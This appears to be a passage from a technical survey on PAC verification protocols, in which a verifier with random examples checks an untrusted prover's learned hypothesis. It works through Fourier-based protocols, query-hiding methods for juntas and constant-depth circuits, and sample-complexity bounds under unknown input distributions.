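**In every row, at most τ/4 of the answers are false.** Take a set T with a coefficient of at least 0.1. Each input in a row is uniformly random, so f agrees with T's parity on at least 55% of them on average. By falsifying τ/4 = 2.5% of the answers, the prover can lower the share of correct votes by at most 2.5 percentage points, to 52.5%. So the vote on a bit fails only if f's agreement with the parity in that row is at least 2.5 percentage points below its expected value.

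Chebyshev's inequality makes this unlikely. There are N = 2²⁶ − 1 votes on each bit, each with variance at most ¼, and any two of them are either uncorrelated or slightly negatively correlated. The chance that a given vote fails is at most

1/(4N · 0.025²) ≈ 0.000006

All 100 bits must be correct for each of at most 100 heavy sets, which takes at most 10,000 votes. The chance that any vote fails is therefore at most about 6%. Goldwasser and colleagues require only that the round list every heavy set with probability at least ½. They reserve half of the allowed failure probability for the case where the verifier's examples are linearly dependent, meaning that some of them add up to zero. For 26 random strings of 100 bits, the chance of this is below 2⁻⁷⁴.

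One round catches a liar only rarely, so the verifier repeats the protocol with fresh examples and a fresh index each time, and merges the lists. It rejects if it finds a contradiction in any round. For the example with δ = 0.01 there are 26,583 rounds, and a cheating prover has two ways to get through them:

- If it keeps its lies below the line in seven rounds or more, each of those rounds has at least an even chance of producing a complete list. All seven fail with probability at most 2⁻⁷, or 0.8%.
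- If it does so in six rounds or fewer, it has to survive at least 26,577 rounds with a 1 in 4,000 chance of being caught in each. The probability of this is about 0.13%.

This count assumes that the prover decides whether to answer honestly before the round begins, but the prover sees the basis of H first. It could therefore answer honestly only when H happens to give an incomplete list anyway. This helps it little in the example, because at most 6% of the sets H are of that kind. With any other H, the prover must either risk rejection or let the verifier get the complete list. The probability that the verifier neither rejects nor gets the complete list in one round is therefore at most 0.06 + 0.94 · (1 − 1/4000). The probability that this happens in all 26,583 rounds is at most about 0.2%.

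The verifier is protected even against a prover with unlimited computing power, because the prover does not know i* or the private examples. The verifier never rejects an honest prover, and it gets a complete list from one unless every round fails.

### What the proof's constants cost

Goldwasser and colleagues give explicit formulas for the costs. With logarithms to base 2, which fit their proof, the example comes out as follows:

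| Quantity | Formula | n = 100, τ = 0.1, δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples per round (m) | log₂(40n/τ⁴ + 1), rounded up | 26 |
| Rounds (r) | (4n/τ + 1) · log₂(1/δ), rounded up | 26,583 |
| Random examples in total | r · m | about 690,000 |
| Prover's queries | r · n · 2ᵐ | about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ |

The number of random examples grows slightly faster than n/τ, though in a later protocol by Gur and colleagues it does not depend on n. The number of queries grows as n³/τ⁵. A factor of 1/τ comes from the number of rounds, and a factor of 1/τ² comes from Chebyshev's inequality. Another 1/τ² arises because the votes must succeed for all heavy sets at once, and there can be up to 1/τ² of them.

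At one bit per answer, the prover would have to send the verifier about 22 terabytes. If no one else had to check the result, about two million queries would be enough for the prover to find one parity with a coefficient of 0.1 with probability one half, by the formula in *The Goldreich-Levin Theorem*. In this example, letting the verifier check the result takes about a hundred million times as many queries.

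These figures come from a proof meant to establish polynomial growth, not from measurements of a running system. Much of their size is due to loose bounds in the proof. When the verifier checks a row in which 2.5% of the answers are false, the proof uses only the chance that a single one of the 26 known inputs reveals a false answer. But the positions of any two known inputs in the row are nearly independent, so the probability that at least one of the 26 reveals a false answer is at least 0.4. With that figure and the 6% from above, about 1,200 rounds would give the same guarantee, using about 32,000 random examples and 8 × 10¹² queries.

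The number of examples and queries also depends heavily on the threshold. If the verifier only needed to be sure of finding a parity as strong as the withheld one, whose coefficient is 0.8, the original formulas would give 14 examples per round, 3,329 rounds, about 47,000 random examples and 5.5 billion queries. But a higher threshold gives a weaker guarantee. With τ = 0.1, a parity missing from the list has an error above 45%, whereas with τ = 0.8 its error could be just above 10%.

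Without a prover, the guessing method from the previous section would find a parity that is right on 55% of inputs only about once in 10²⁶ attempts.

The verifier's work is polynomial but still large. If it carried out step 5 literally, it would count 2²⁶ votes for each of 100 bits and each of 2²⁶ combinations, or about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per round. A fast Walsh–Hadamard transform, a relative of the fast Fourier transform, handles all the combinations together and reduces this to about 1.7 × 10¹¹. To avoid delay, the two parties can run the rounds in parallel, with the verifier sending all its bases in one message and the prover returning all its answers in another.

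### From the list to a hypothesis

The benchmark class in this part of the paper consists of the t-sparse functions, which are real-valued functions with at most t nonzero Fourier coefficients. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that their protocol verifies this class with α = 1, where squared loss takes the place of error. Once the verifier has its list L, it needs no more help from the prover. It estimates the coefficient of every set on the list from fresh random examples and outputs

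h(x) = Σ_{T in L} a_T · χ_T(x)

where a_T is its estimate of f̂(T), the average of y · χ_T(x) over the examples. (The algorithm printed in the paper adds up these products without dividing by their number, which must be a slip, since the accompanying proof treats the result as an average.)

To see that h is good enough, recall from the first section that its loss has two parts, one from imprecise estimates and one from coefficients missing from the list. The verifier makes its estimates accurate enough to keep the first part below ε/8. For the second part, let W be the set of at most t parities that the best t-sparse function uses. Missing coefficients outside W cost that function just as much as they cost h. Missing coefficients inside W are all smaller than τ, and there are at most t of them, so they add at most tτ². Altogether,

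loss(h) ≤ best loss in class + tτ² + ε/8

The last two terms stay below ε if τ² ≤ ε/(2t). For t = 5 and ε = 0.1, τ = 0.1 is enough. Goldwasser and colleagues use a longer argument and set τ = ε/(4t), which is 0.005 in this case. This threshold is 20 times lower and would multiply the number of queries by about three million, although either threshold gives polynomial time.

False entries are harmless in principle, but the rounds in the example may put up to 3.6 × 10¹² sets on the list, almost all of them false. To keep so many small estimation errors from adding up, the verifier would need around 2 × 10¹⁶ random examples. It needs far fewer if it first shortens the list, an option the paper mentions in a footnote. About 112,000 examples are enough to estimate every coefficient on the list to within 0.025. If the verifier keeps only the sets whose estimates are at least 0.075 in magnitude,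 it keeps every heavy one. Each set it keeps has a true coefficient of at least 0.05 in magnitude, so by Parseval's identity at most 400 remain. The verifier can then estimate those coefficients more precisely from fewer than a million examples.

The verification is improper, because h may contain more than t parities. Since h is also real-valued, a client who wants a classifier has to round it. In the withheld-parity example, h is close to 0.8 · χ_S. Its squared loss is about 0.36, but its sign is χ_S, which has an error of 10%.

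In general, rounding weakens the guarantee. If some t-sparse function with values ±1 has error e, then the best real-valued t-sparse function has a squared loss of at most 4e(1 − e). Rounding h gives an error no greater than h's squared loss, which is at most 4e(1 − e) + ε. For e = 0.1, this bound is 36% plus ε, though the example shows that the actual error can be much lower. Caro, Hinsche and colleagues (2023), in *Classical Verification of Quantum Learning*, measure classification error directly when they verify a quantum learner of sparse functions, and obtain α = 2. The value α = 1 in the protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues therefore applies to squared loss, not to the share of wrong labels.

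Many familiar kinds of function are sparse or nearly sparse. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) cites a result by Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour that the absolute values of the coefficients of a decision tree of size s add up to at most s. Dropping every coefficient below ε/s in absolute value therefore changes the tree by a squared loss of at most ε and leaves at most s²/ε coefficients, or at most 640 for a tree of size 8 and ε = 0.1. Goldwasser and colleagues also mention formulas that are an OR of short ANDs, and constant-depth circuits.

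For other targets, the protocol can succeed and still deliver a useless model. The parity of ten ANDs from the first section has no coefficient larger than 0.001, so the correct list for τ = 0.1 is empty. After cleaning up, the verifier outputs the constant 0, whose loss is 1. This meets the goal because no function with only a few parities does noticeably better. The client learns that even an honest prover could not have offered a better sparse model.

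### Where the proof uses uniform inputs and fixed labels

Uniform inputs matter first because they hide the index i*. Suppose the first two bits of every real input were equal. If i* is neither 1 nor 2, the first two bits of every string in H are also equal, and the prover can see this from the basis. It then knows that the verifier will not check rows 1 and 2, so it can lie there without risk. Reversing its answers in row 1 makes every recovered set wrong about the first bit. If i* is 1 or 2, some string in the basis has different first two bits, so the prover learns that the verifier will check row 1 or row 2, though not which, and no other row. It can then reverse its answers in row 3, for example, and make every recovered set wrong about the third bit.

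The majority vote also needs uniform inputs. A coefficient of 0.1 guarantees 55% agreement only on average over all strings, and the vote relies on about the same agreement among the inputs z ⊕ eᵢ. With the two equal bits, flipping one produces a string that never occurs as a real input, so agreement on real inputs would give no information about the label there.

The last step uses the assumption of uniform inputs twice. First, random examples give unbiased estimates of the Fourier coefficients only because those coefficients are averages over uniform inputs. Second, the loss of h is a sum of separate contributions from each parity only because different parities are uncorrelated under uniform inputs. If the first two bits were always equal, for example, the parities on {1} and {2} would agree on every input that occurs, and their contributions could not be added separately.

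The comparison in step 4 requires fixed labels because it treats a single contradiction as proof of a lie. If noise flipped each label in the verifier's examples with probability 0.1, while the prover's queries still returned the correct values, an honest prover would pass the comparison in only 6.5% of rounds, since 0.9²⁶ ≈ 0.065, and would have practically no chance of passing all of them. If the verifier instead tolerated a contradiction rate of about 10%, a prover who falsified 5% of the answers in one of the 100 rows would raise the average rate only to 10.04%, and the verifier would have to know the noise rate very precisely to notice. A later section covers noisy labels.

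## Hiding known examples among queries: parities, juntas and small circuits

The protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues hides known examples among the queries of one particular algorithm. Gur and colleagues generalize this method so that a verifier with random examples can run any checking procedure whose membership queries have a suitable structure, with an untrusted prover answering the queries. They apply it to the largest Fourier coefficients, to functions of a few unknown bits and to circuits of constant depth.

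### One known example among Q queries

Suppose a verifier could check the prover's claim if it were able to make Q membership queries. The prover first commits to its claim, for example by sending a hypothesis. The two parties then go through many rounds of the following steps, which they can run in parallel:

1. The verifier draws one random example (a, f(a)) and picks a random position among the Q queries for the input a.
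2. It generates the other Q − 1 queries to go with a, and sends the whole set to the prover without labels.
3. The prover returns Q labels. If the label for a is wrong, the verifier rejects.
4. Otherwise, the verifier runs its check on the answers as if it had made the queries itself.

If the prover cannot tell which of the Q queries is the known example a, a single false answer falls on a with probability 1/Q. For Q = 100, one false answer goes undetected with probability 0.99. If the prover gives one false answer in each of 460 rounds, all of them go undetected with probability 0.99⁴⁶⁰, just under 1%.

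A careful prover would lie in only a few rounds. Gur and colleagues therefore use many more rounds, 200 · Q · ln(1/δ), and reject if more than half of the checks fail. For Q = 100 and δ = 0.01, this is about 92,000 rounds. A prover who lies in at least 461 of them is caught with probability 99%. Fewer lies would affect only about half a percent of the rounds, too few to change the majority result.

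The number of rounds is proportional to Q. Each round uses one of the verifier's labelled examples and Q labels from the prover, so the verifier needs on the order of Q examples and the prover supplies on the order of Q² labels. Gur and colleagues state O(Q²) examples in their paper's overview, but they prove the smaller figure, Q · log(1/δ), in their theorem and also gave the linear count in a 2024 talk.

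### What would give the example away

Gur and colleagues call a set of Q queries embeddable if the verifier can build it around a random example so that the set has exactly the same distribution as an ordinary one and the example is equally likely to be at each of the Q positions. A simple case is a set of three queries x, y and x ⊕ y, where x and y are random. To put its random example a in third place, the verifier draws x at random and sets y = a ⊕ x. The resulting triple has the same distribution as an ordinary one.

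Their basic theorem needs three conditions, and a prover could exploit a failure of any of them.

Each query must be uniformly distributed on its own, like the random examples. Suppose one of the hundred queries is always the all-zero string. A random 100-bit example is almost never all zeros, so the prover knows the planted example is elsewhere and can lie about the all-zero string without risk.

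The verifier must also be able to generate the remaining queries efficiently once it has fixed one of them. Suppose the queries are x and g(x), each uniformly distributed, where g is a one-way permutation of the n-bit strings, meaning it is easy to compute but hard to invert. If the verifier knows the target's value at a, it can use a as the first query and compute g(a) as the second. To use a as the second query, it would have to find an x with g(x) = a, which is hard. The known example therefore always comes first, and the prover can lie about the second query in every pair without contradicting a known example.

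Finally, the verifier must fix all its queries before seeing any answers. Suppose instead that it asks for the label of x, then flips the first bit of x if the label is 0, or the second bit if it is 1, and queries the result. To plant a as the second query, it could choose x = a ⊕ e₁, which works only if the label of x is 0. If the label is 1, the verifier should flip the second bit, but it has to flip the first to reach a, so the prover recognises a as the planted example.

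### Is there a heavy parity that the prover left out?

In the second section, a prover withheld a parity with a coefficient of 0.8 and claimed that no parity beats random guessing. Gur and colleagues' approach gives a quick way to refute this. Write the labels as 1 and −1 again, draw three random inputs x, y and z, and multiply four labels:

f(x) · f(y) · f(z) · f(x ⊕ y ⊕ z)

The average of this product is the sum of the fourth powers of all the Fourier coefficients. This follows from writing each f as its sum of parities and expanding the product. Averaging over x cancels every term in which the parity at x differs from the parity at the fourth point. Averaging over y and z does the same for the parities at those points, so the only terms left have the same parity at all four points.

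For the target with the withheld parity, the average is 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41. If no coefficient exceeded 0.1, the average would be at most 0.01, because each fourth power is at most 0.01 times the square, and the squares sum to 1. The verifier can plant one known example in each set of four, and Gur and colleagues note that a false label then falls on the known example with probability ¼. With 1,000 sets, honest answers average above 0.3 with probability over 99%. To bring that average below 0.2, the prover must reverse at least 50 products, and the chance that none of the false labels falls on a known example is below one in a million.

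The verifier can therefore detect the lie with a thousand random examples, whether the inputs have 100 bits or a million. It learns that a strong parity exists but not which one.

### Separating the parities into groups

A single sum of fourth powers is not enough to check a list of the t largest coefficients, because very different sets of coefficients can give nearly the same sum. One hundred coefficients of 0.1 give 0.01, and one coefficient of 0.32 with the rest tiny gives about the same. Gur and colleagues therefore split the parities into groups and compute a separate sum for each.

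They choose s random strings r₁, …, r_s and group together the parities that agree on all of them. Each group is an affine subspace, meaning a shifted copy of a subspace, of the n-bit strings that index the parities. There are 2^s groups, and two different parities land in the same one with probability 2^(−s). With s = 20 there are about a million groups, and a hundred heavy parities form 4,950 pairs, so the chance that some pair shares a group is at most 0.5% for any n.

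The Goldreich–Levin version that splits parities by their bits must go through all n bits to isolate a single parity. It also uses earlier answers to decide which groups to split further, which would break the rule against adaptive queries. The random strings instead create all the groups at once.

To get the sum for one group, the verifier adds a random combination v of the strings r₁, …, r_s to the fourth input:

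Σ_{T in group} f̂(T)⁴ = E[χ(v) · f(x) · f(y) · f(z) · f(x ⊕ y ⊕ z ⊕ v)]

Here χ is any parity from the group. All parities in the group agree at v, because they agree at the strings that make up v. So for a parity T in the group, the factor χ(v) · χ_T(v) is always 1. For any other parity, it is 1 half of the time and −1 the other half, so that parity's contribution cancels. The same labels work for every group, because only the sign χ(v) differs between groups.

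Each of the four queries is uniform, and the verifier can plant an example at any of them. To plant one at the fourth, it draws x, y and v at random and sets z = a ⊕ x ⊕ y ⊕ v.

The verifier wants the largest coefficient in each group, and the fourth root of the sum comes close to it. Suppose at most one coefficient in the group exceeds a small number η in absolute value. Every other fourth power is at most η² times the corresponding square, and all the squares together add up to at most 1, so

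max⁴ ≤ Σ f̂(T)⁴ ≤ max⁴ + η²

The fourth root is therefore within √η of the largest coefficient. Using squares would give a less accurate estimate. If a group contains one coefficient of 0.3 and a thousand of 0.02, the squares sum to 0.49, whose square root is 0.7. The fourth powers sum to about 0.0083, whose fourth root is 0.301.

### Checking the t largest coefficients

In the full protocol, the prover sends t parities and claims that they have the largest coefficients. The verifier estimates these coefficients from random examples. It then uses the prover's labels to estimate the largest coefficient in every group. The verifier rejects if the estimate for any group without a listed parity exceeds the smallest estimate for a listed parity by more than 2ε/3.

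Suppose the prover left out a parity whose coefficient is more than ε larger than that of some parity on the list. With high probability, the omitted parity is in a different group from every listed parity. All estimates are accurate to within ε/6, so the estimated gap is still more than 2ε/3, and the verifier rejects. By the same arithmetic, an honest prover whose list is accurate to within ε/3 passes.

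The number of random examples the verifier needs is polynomial in t and 1/ε and does not depend on n. To find every coefficient of at least τ, the verifier can set t = 4/τ² and ε = τ/2. The honest prover runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm and makes a number of queries polynomial in n, t and 1/ε.

The number of examples does not depend on n, but it is large because fourth powers of small coefficients are very small. A coefficient of 0.1 adds only 0.0001 to the sum for its group, and telling an average of 0.0001 from zero with 99% confidence takes about two billion sets of four labels. Even with one planted example per set, that requires about two billion examples. For the same threshold, the formulas of Goldwasser and colleagues give 690,000 examples with 100-bit inputs and reach two billion only at about 200,000 bits. The older protocol therefore needs fewer examples for short inputs, though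 it requires far more labels from the prover.

In the older protocol, the verifier computes the list itself from the prover's answers. If a list in the newer protocol omits a parity, the verifier can only reject the list, because it does not know which parity is missing.

### Functions of a few unknown bits

A k-junta is a function that depends on only k of its n input bits. For example, the AND of the first two bits of a 100-bit input is a 2-junta. A learner does not know in advance which bits matter.

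For this class, Gur and colleagues use a more general idea. The verifier measures the error of the prover's hypothesis, as in a held-out test, separately estimates the lowest error achieved by any function in the class, and accepts if the two are close. A held-out test does not give this lowest error, but estimating it can be easier than finding a function that achieves it.

Suppose ε = 0.06, both estimates are accurate to within 0.01, and the verifier accepts if they differ by at most 0.04. If the best junta has error 0.10, a hypothesis with error 0.12 always passes, because the estimates differ by at most 0.04. A hypothesis with error 0.17 fails, because the estimates differ by at least 0.05.

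To estimate the best error, the verifier uses a tolerant tester by Anindya De, Elchanan Mossel and Joe Neeman (2019). A tolerant tester distinguishes functions whose distance from a class is below one threshold from functions whose distance is above a slightly higher one, whereas an ordinary property tester distinguishes functions in the class from functions far from it. The verifier can estimate the distance by binary search, repeating the test with different thresholds. The tester makes 2^k · poly(k/ε) membership queries, independent of n.

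Most of these queries are sums of random strings, so the verifier can hide its examples as before. The tester also uses triples x, y, z in which the three bits at each position are never all equal. The six permitted combinations are equally likely at each position, so any two of the strings agree in about a third of the positions.

The paper's recipe for hiding an example in such a triple has a mistake. It puts the example at z, draws y uniformly at random, and then sets each bit of x to the opposite of y's bit or z's bit, with equal probability. This makes y and z agree in about half of the positions, while x agrees with each of them in only about a quarter. With 100 bits, a prover could usually tell that x is not the planted example and lie about it freely. To fix this, the verifier can make y agree with z at each position with probability ⅓. Where they agree, x takes the opposite bit,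 and where they differ, x takes a random one.

With the query-to-sample reduction, the verifier needs 2^k · poly(k/ε) random examples. This bound relies on the reduction being linear in Q, since a quadratic one would give 4^k. The honest prover's learner uses about k · 2^k · log(n)/ε² examples. The log n factor arises because the learner must identify one set of k input bits among all such sets, which takes about k log n bits of information. The verifier's bound has no such factor because the verifier only needs to know the best error, which is a single number.

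For realistic inputs, dropping a factor of log n saves little, since log n only doubles when n goes from a thousand bits to a million. The verifier saves more in running time. The bound on the honest prover's time contains a factor polynomial in n^k, and for n = 1,000 and k = 5 there are about 8 trillion ways to choose k of the n bits. The verifier's bound contains a factor polynomial in 2^(k²), but its power of n does not grow with k.

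### Circuits of constant depth

The class AC⁰[2] consists of the functions that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can compute with AND, OR, NOT and XOR gates, where a gate may take any number of inputs. One XOR gate computes a parity, so the class contains all parities. It also contains the first section's parity of ten ANDs, which has no heavy Fourier coefficient and made the protocol for sparse functions fail.

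The verifier delegates the queries of a learner by Marco Carmosino, Russell Impagliazzo, Valentine Kabanets and Antonina Kolokolova (2017), which turns a method for proving that circuits are weak into a method for learning them:

1. The learner takes a random string, the seed, which is longer than an input, and marks L overlapping sets of n positions in it. Any two sets share at most log L positions. Applying f to the bits in each set gives L labels. This construction is the Nisan–Wigderson generator.
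2. Read the L labels as the table of values of a function of log L bits. If f is close enough to an AC⁰[2] circuit, this new function is usually close to a small AC⁰[2] circuit too.
3. Lower bounds by Alexander Razborov and Roman Smolensky yield an efficient test that rejects all tables close to such circuits but accepts at least half of all random tables. The test can therefore tell the L labels from L coin flips.
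4. If the test can do this, then at some position the earlier labels must contain information about the next one. The learner picks a position i at random, places a new input x in the i-th set, and replaces the labels from i onwards with coin flips. The test's verdict then gives a guess at f(x). For a good choice of i and the other random bits, the guess is right with probability about ½ + 1/L over random inputs.

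To turn a slight advantage into a small error, the learner applies these steps to a harder function, which takes k inputs and returns the parity of f's labels on a chosen subset of them. A circuit that predicts this parity slightly better than chance can be decoded into one that predicts f with few errors. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm is one of the decoding steps.

The fourth step determines which queries the learner makes. To evaluate the test on a new x, the learner needs the labels for the sets before the i-th. Changing x affects an earlier set only in the positions it shares with the i-th set. There are at most log L such positions, so each earlier set can take at most L different values. The learner asks for the labels of all these values in advance.

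The queries therefore come in blocks, in which some bits are random but fixed and the others run through all combinations. They break the condition that each query be uniform, since the first query in a block always has zeros in the free positions. Gur and colleagues show that the verifier can hide an example anyway. It chooses a block with probability proportional to the block's size and copies the example's bits into the fixed positions. If the example is 101101 and the last two positions are free, the block is

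101100, 101101, 101110, 101111

The example is equally likely to be any of the four, because its last two bits are random. The fixed bits 1011 are random too, as in every block. The hard part of the proof is showing that this remains true when the sets overlap and blocks share bits of the seed.

To choose k, the learner also needs to know the best error in the class, which the verifier does not know. The verifier therefore repeats the protocol for guesses of ¼, ⅛ and so on, about ½ log² n in all, getting one hypothesis from each. It then measures each one's error on fresh random examples and outputs the one with the lowest error.

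For circuits of depth d, the final error is at most O(log^(16d+8) n) times the best error in the class. Both parties run in time 2^O(log^(4d+2) n), which also bounds the number of examples. This bound is quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent is a power of log n rather than a constant multiple of log n, as it would be for a polynomial. The theorem assumes the best error is above n^(−½ log n). Verification is improper, meaning that the output need not be an AC⁰[2] circuit.

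These bounds give no useful guarantee for inputs of practical size. For d = 2 and n = 1,000, with the hidden constants set to 1, the error factor is about 10⁴⁰. The theorem allows a best error no smaller than about 10⁻¹⁵, so the permitted error is always above 100%. The bound on the number of examples falls below 2ⁿ, the number of possible inputs, only when n exceeds about 5 × 10¹⁷. The result matters because of how the bounds grow with n, and because nobody knows how to match them without a prover.

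### What learning these circuits alone would imply

Gur and colleagues point out that an agnostic learner for AC⁰[2] that used only random examples and quasi-polynomial time would also solve LPN in quasi-polynomial time. Suppose we give such a learner examples of a hidden parity with 10% of the labels flipped at random. The parity belongs to the class and has an error of 10%, so with α = 1 the learner must return a hypothesis h with an error of at most 10% + ε. The noise on new inputs is independent of h, so if h disagreed with the parity on a share p of inputs, its error would be 0.1 + 0.8p. So p is at most ε/0.8, which is 10% for ε = 0.08.

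The learner has h as a circuit, so it can now evaluate h on any input. It can therefore recover the hidden parity from h by the same majority vote that the honest prover used on f in the second section. This would be much faster than the fastest known algorithm for LPN, which takes time 2^O(n/log n).

If the learner achieved only the polylogarithmic error factor of the protocol above, the argument would need a lower noise rate θ, below one over a power of log n. At that rate, guessing n correct equations still takes about e^(θn) attempts, far more than quasi-polynomial. Even in the realizable case, learning AC⁰[2] in quasi-polynomial time from random examples alone is a long-standing open problem.

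Gur and colleagues extend the protocol to circuits that count modulo another prime instead of 2. They also show that if someone finds a suitable efficient test for functions close to a stronger class of circuits, a verifier can handle that class in subexponential time, with an error factor of n^γ for a small constant γ.

### Queries that depend on earlier answers

Gur and colleagues leave open whether a verifier can hide examples among adaptive queries, which depend on earlier answers or on the prover's messages. A verifier can always avoid adaptivity by asking in advance every question it might ask. Ten sequential yes-or-no questions then become up to 1,023, which may be acceptable if the whole set is embeddable, but a hundred become up to about 10³⁰.

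In a related setting, *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) gives single-prover proofs for computations that query an oracle, whether the queries are fixed in advance or adaptive. The computation's result must be robust to a small share of wrong answers, and the verifier checks some of the answers against the oracle. A verifier with only random examples cannot check the answer for an input it has not drawn.

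Gur and colleagues also ask exactly which query distributions allow hiding, and whether planting several examples in one set could help with adaptive queries. For AC⁰[2], they ask whether one could use the algebra behind the Razborov–Smolensky lower bounds to replace the polylogarithmic factor with an additive ε. It is also unclear how much interaction verification requires, and they know of no benchmark class that needs more than two rounds.

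## Unknown input distributions: when verifying is cheaper than learning and when it is not

The interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol and its successors rely on uniform inputs, but a client with real data seldom knows how its inputs are distributed. Suppose instead that the distribution D is unknown and both parties have only random examples from it. The prover's advantage is then that it can obtain more examples.

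Verification is worthwhile only if the verifier needs fewer examples than it would to learn alone. For a benchmark class of VC dimension d, agnostic learning takes on the order of d/ε² examples when D can be any distribution. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that is about a million examples. As before, the hard part is establishing that no function in the class does much better than the prover's hypothesis.

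### A certificate for one threshold

An increasing threshold function takes a number x between 0 and 1 and predicts 0 if x is below some cut-off t, and 1 otherwise. A clinic might use one to predict a disease from the level of a substance in the blood. Suppose 20% of the data are ill patients with levels below 0.4, and another 20% are healthy patients with levels above 0.6. A cut-off below 0.4 misclassifies those healthy patients, and a cut-off of 0.4 or more misclassifies those ill patients. Every threshold function therefore has an error of at least 20%.

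Goldwasser and colleagues call this kind of evidence a certificate of loss, where "loss" means error. It consists of two numbers a ≤ b and a claimed error ℓ. The prover claims that ones to the left of a and zeros to the right of b each make up a share ℓ of the data. The verifier checks both shares on random examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 7,500 examples are enough to estimate both shares to within 0.02 with probability 0.99.

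Such a certificate can fall short of the true best error. If x is uniform and the labels are coin flips, every threshold function has error ½. Points labeled 1 to the left of a make up a/2 of the data, and points labeled 0 to the right of b make up (1 − b)/2. Since a ≤ b, the smaller of these shares is at most ¼, half the true best error.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the best certificate always reaches at least half of the best error, provided no single value of x has positive probability. Suppose the best cut-off t has an error of 20%, made up of 14% ones to its left and 6% zeros to its right. The prover starts with a = t and moves a left, past ones worth 4% of the data, until only 10% remain to its left. The zeros between a and t must also make up at least 4%, because otherwise moving the cut-off from t to a would lower the error. The prover can therefore move b left from t, without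 passing a, until the zeros to its right grow from 6% to 10%. This gives a certificate for 10%, half of the best error.

An honest prover may be able to certify a lower bound of only half the best possible error, so the verifier accepts hypotheses with errors up to about twice the certified bound, which gives α = 2. The client can sometimes conclude more, as when the certificate shows that the best possible error is at least 20% and the hypothesis has an error of 22%. The hypothesis is then within about two percentage points of the best.

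For one threshold the protocol saves nothing, since learning a threshold also takes on the order of 1/ε² examples.

### Ten thousand thresholds

Now suppose there are d clinics, each with its own cut-off. A function in the benchmark class consists of d thresholds, and the class has VC dimension d. The certificate contains a pair (aᵢ, bᵢ) and an error ℓᵢ for each clinic. If the certificate is accurate, every function in the class has error at least the sum of the ℓᵢ.

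The verifier only has to test whether the certificate as a whole is accurate. With 10,000 clinics, estimating 20,000 separate shares would take as many examples as learning. Instead, the verifier sorts its examples into 2d + 1 bins. Each clinic has one bin for ones to the left of aᵢ and one for zeros to the right of bᵢ, and the last bin takes everything else. The certificate specifies a probability for every bin, so the verifier can use identity testing, the standard problem of testing whether examples come from a fully specified distribution. For k bins, this takes on the order of √k examples, whereas estimating all the probabilities takes on the order of k.

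The square root arises because the test can use pairs of examples. If 20,000 bins are equally likely, 1,000 examples contain about 25 pairs that share a bin. If half the bins instead have probability zero and the rest are twice as likely, there are about 50. The verifier will usually notice the difference, even though its examples fall in at most a twentieth of the bins.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the verifier needs at most on the order of √d · log d · log(1/δ)/ε⁶ examples, while learning to within the same factor of 2 takes at least on the order of d/log d. Because of the factor 1/ε⁶, the verifier's bound falls below d/ε² only when d exceeds about 6 × 10¹⁰, with ε = 0.1 and all constants set to 1. Goldwasser and colleagues believe that 1/ε² is achievable. The bound for the honest prover grows roughly as d³, so the prover needs far more data than a learner would. This is because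 the verifier's test reliably accepts a certificate only if it is nearly exact, and the permitted discrepancy shrinks slightly faster than 1/√d.

The verifier could not save as much by estimating the best error itself. Goldwasser and colleagues show this by turning species counting into a threshold problem. Suppose a forest has at most d species, and each species present makes up at least 1/d of the animals. Give every species its own threshold. Half of the data points are ones, spread over the species in proportion to their animals. The other half are zeros, spread evenly over all d species and placed to the right of the ones. For a species that is present, the threshold must get either the ones or the zeros wrong, and the smaller of these errors is 1/(2d). An absent species has only zeros, so its threshold makes no error. With d = 1,000 and 600 species present, the best error is 600/2,000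 = 30%. Anyone who can estimate the best error can therefore estimate the number of species. Gregory Valiant and Paul Valiant proved that this takes on the order of d/log d sightings.

*PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2026) removes the factor of 2. Its protocol covers functions that are 1 on a union of d intervals and 0 elsewhere, and also works for d thresholds. The prover divides the line into about d/ε cells, each holding an ε/d share of the data, and reports the shares of ones and zeros in each cell. A union of d intervals has at most 2d endpoints, so its function is constant on all but at most 2d cells, which together hold at most 2ε of the data. The report therefore determines the error of every such function to within about 2ε, and choosing a smaller ε tightens this bound.

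The verifier's identity test on about 2d/ε bins takes on the order of √(d/ε)/ε² = √d/ε^2.5 examples. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, this is about 32,000 examples with constants set to 1, compared with a million for learning. The honest prover needs on the order of d²/ε⁴ examples.

### The least any verifier needs

Mutreja and Shafer also prove that the saving is at most quadratic. If D can be any distribution, verifying a class of VC dimension d takes at least on the order of √d/ε² examples. This holds even if the output may come from outside the class and the prover has unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of D.

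The proof takes d inputs that the class can label in every possible way and makes them equally likely. Compare two cases, with ε = 0.1:

- Every label is a fair coin flip, so no function beats an error of 50%.
- Each input has a secret bias, and its label is 1 with probability either 55% or 45%. Some function in the class predicts the likelier label for every input, so the best error is 45%.

In the biased case, a dishonest prover can behave exactly as an honest one would if the labels were fair coin flips. The verifier can detect this only from inputs it draws more than once. Two labels of the same input agree 50.5% of the time if they are biased (0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505) and 50% of the time if they are fair. Detecting this difference takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ = 10,000 pairs. Since m examples contain about m²/(2d) pairs with the same input, the verifier needs on the order of √d/ε² examples.

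For d = 1,000,000, that is about 100,000 examples. A bound by Liam Paninski implies that with only 10,000 examples, the verifier's probability of rejecting differs by at most five percentage points between the two cases.

The difficulty in this argument comes from the noise in the labels, not from the input distribution, since the verifier may know that the d inputs are equally likely.

### A class that costs nearly as much to verify as to learn

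An unknown input distribution can make verification difficult even when every label is 1. Goldwasser and colleagues show this with a class of functions on a set of 2d² inputs. Each function predicts 1 on a random half of the inputs and 0 on the other half, so it is wrong exactly where it predicts 0. The best function is therefore the one whose zeros have the lowest total probability, and the labels don't help identify it.

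If all inputs are equally likely, every function in the class has an error of 50%, and the verifier may accept any of them. Suppose instead that only half of the inputs ever occur, and some function f in the class predicts 1 on exactly that half. Then f has no error, while the construction ensures that any other function in the class predicts 1 on at most three quarters of that half, so its error is at least 25%. A dishonest prover can behave as if all inputs were equally likely, and the verifier has to notice that half of them are missing.

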